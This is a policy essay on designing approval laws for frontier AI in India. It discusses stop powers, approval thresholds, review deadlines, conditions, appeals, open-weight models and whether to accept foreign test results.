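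A law that grants a power to suspend must specify who can use it and what they can stop. *The Law of Stop* (2026) compares such provisions in different laws and finds none in the US executive order on frontier AI or the White House accord. The EU's AI Act requires a stop button for some systems, but the person who can press it works for the organisation using the AI. That person could stop one bank's copy of an agent, but a public authority might need to stop every copy in the country.

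For an Indian startup, the threshold for requiring approval matters more than the design of the approval process. Officials would have to classify models such as Chariot-1, a family of Indian models launched in November. Asianet Newsable reports that it writes text and produces and recognises speech in English and 10 Indian languages. Its developer can also train three sizes of model in one run, so an approval law would have to specify whether they need one application or three.

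Small models can still cause harm. A good speech generator, for example, could help fraudsters imitate a relative on the phone. But a review for frontier dangers such as cyberattacks wouldn't address that risk. Rules on impersonation and labels fit it better and don't require the startup to wait for a decision.

Open-weight models show the limits of all three designs. Suppose a foreign lab posts a model online and 5,000 people in India download it within a day. The lab has no Indian office or revenue, so it has little reason to follow Indian law. Officials could block the website, but people would still have their copies and could share them.

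India could regulate companies that offer services based on the model, since a bank in Mumbai can't ignore Indian law as easily as the foreign lab can. Officials could also download the model, test it without asking anyone, and warn companies about what it can do. But they would need a working laboratory, and criminals would already have the model while officials tested it.

### What an approval rule must specify

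An approval rule has to specify at least the threshold for requiring approval, the evidence needed, the deadline for a decision, what happens if officials don't respond in time, what conditions they can impose, how confidential information is handled, how decisions can be appealed, and whether foreign tests are recognized.

The threshold needs to be easy to change. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that the computing power used in a model's initial training has become a weaker guide to its abilities, because developers now gain more from reinforcement learning and from letting models use more computing power when they answer. Parliament could name the dangers it wants to control in the Act and let the government set the numbers in rules. The law also needs a threshold for testing, such as the number of outsiders with access, or developers will argue that a preview for a million people isn't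 a release.

The evidence should include a safety case for the version the public will use, the results of specified tests, and the names of those who ran them. The rule must also define what result is good enough. If it requires only "adequate safeguards", two officials could read the same report and reach opposite decisions.

The deadline should run from the day the application is complete, and officials should have only a few days to say that something is missing. Otherwise, whenever they fell behind, they could extend the deadline by calling the application incomplete. One pause of fixed length for further tests would be reasonable, because some problems appear only during the review.

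If the authority missed its deadline, the law could take a middle course between automatic approval and automatic refusal by letting the developer open a preview for 10,000 people while the review continued. That would limit the harm from faults in the product and prevent a slow office from blocking a company completely. A preview would be unsafe if the model had already shown a serious ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, so in those cases the developer should have to wait for an explicit decision.

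Officials should be able to approve a model with conditions, such as a limit on the number of users or a requirement that a person confirms each payment. They should also agree with the developer which changes need another review. For example, the developer could correct a chatbot's Hindi every week without a review, but would need one before giving it access to bank accounts or if its score on a hacking test rose sharply.

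The file would contain trade secrets and possibly working methods of attack, so foreign intelligence services would want it. Few officials should see the full version, and they should keep it on secure systems. The authority should still publish each decision, its main reasons and how long it took, so that outsiders could check whether some companies wait much longer than others.

An appeal has to be quick to be useful. If the typical leading model stays ahead for seven weeks, a model approved on appeal after a year will be out of date. A tribunal with technical members could have 30 days to decide, and could allow limited use in the meantime if the danger was small. People affected by a dangerous approval might also need a way to challenge it, though the law would have to stop companies from using such challenges to delay competitors.

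Accepting foreign test results would save India a lot of work. A model's ability to break into a network is the same in London and Delhi, so India could accept a British result if it covered the same version of the model and Indian officials could see the full report. India would still have to test how the model handles Indian languages and payment systems. Foreign testers may not be free to share their results, especially classified American ones, so the rule also has to cover cases where a developer has passed a test but Indian officials aren't allowed to read the results.
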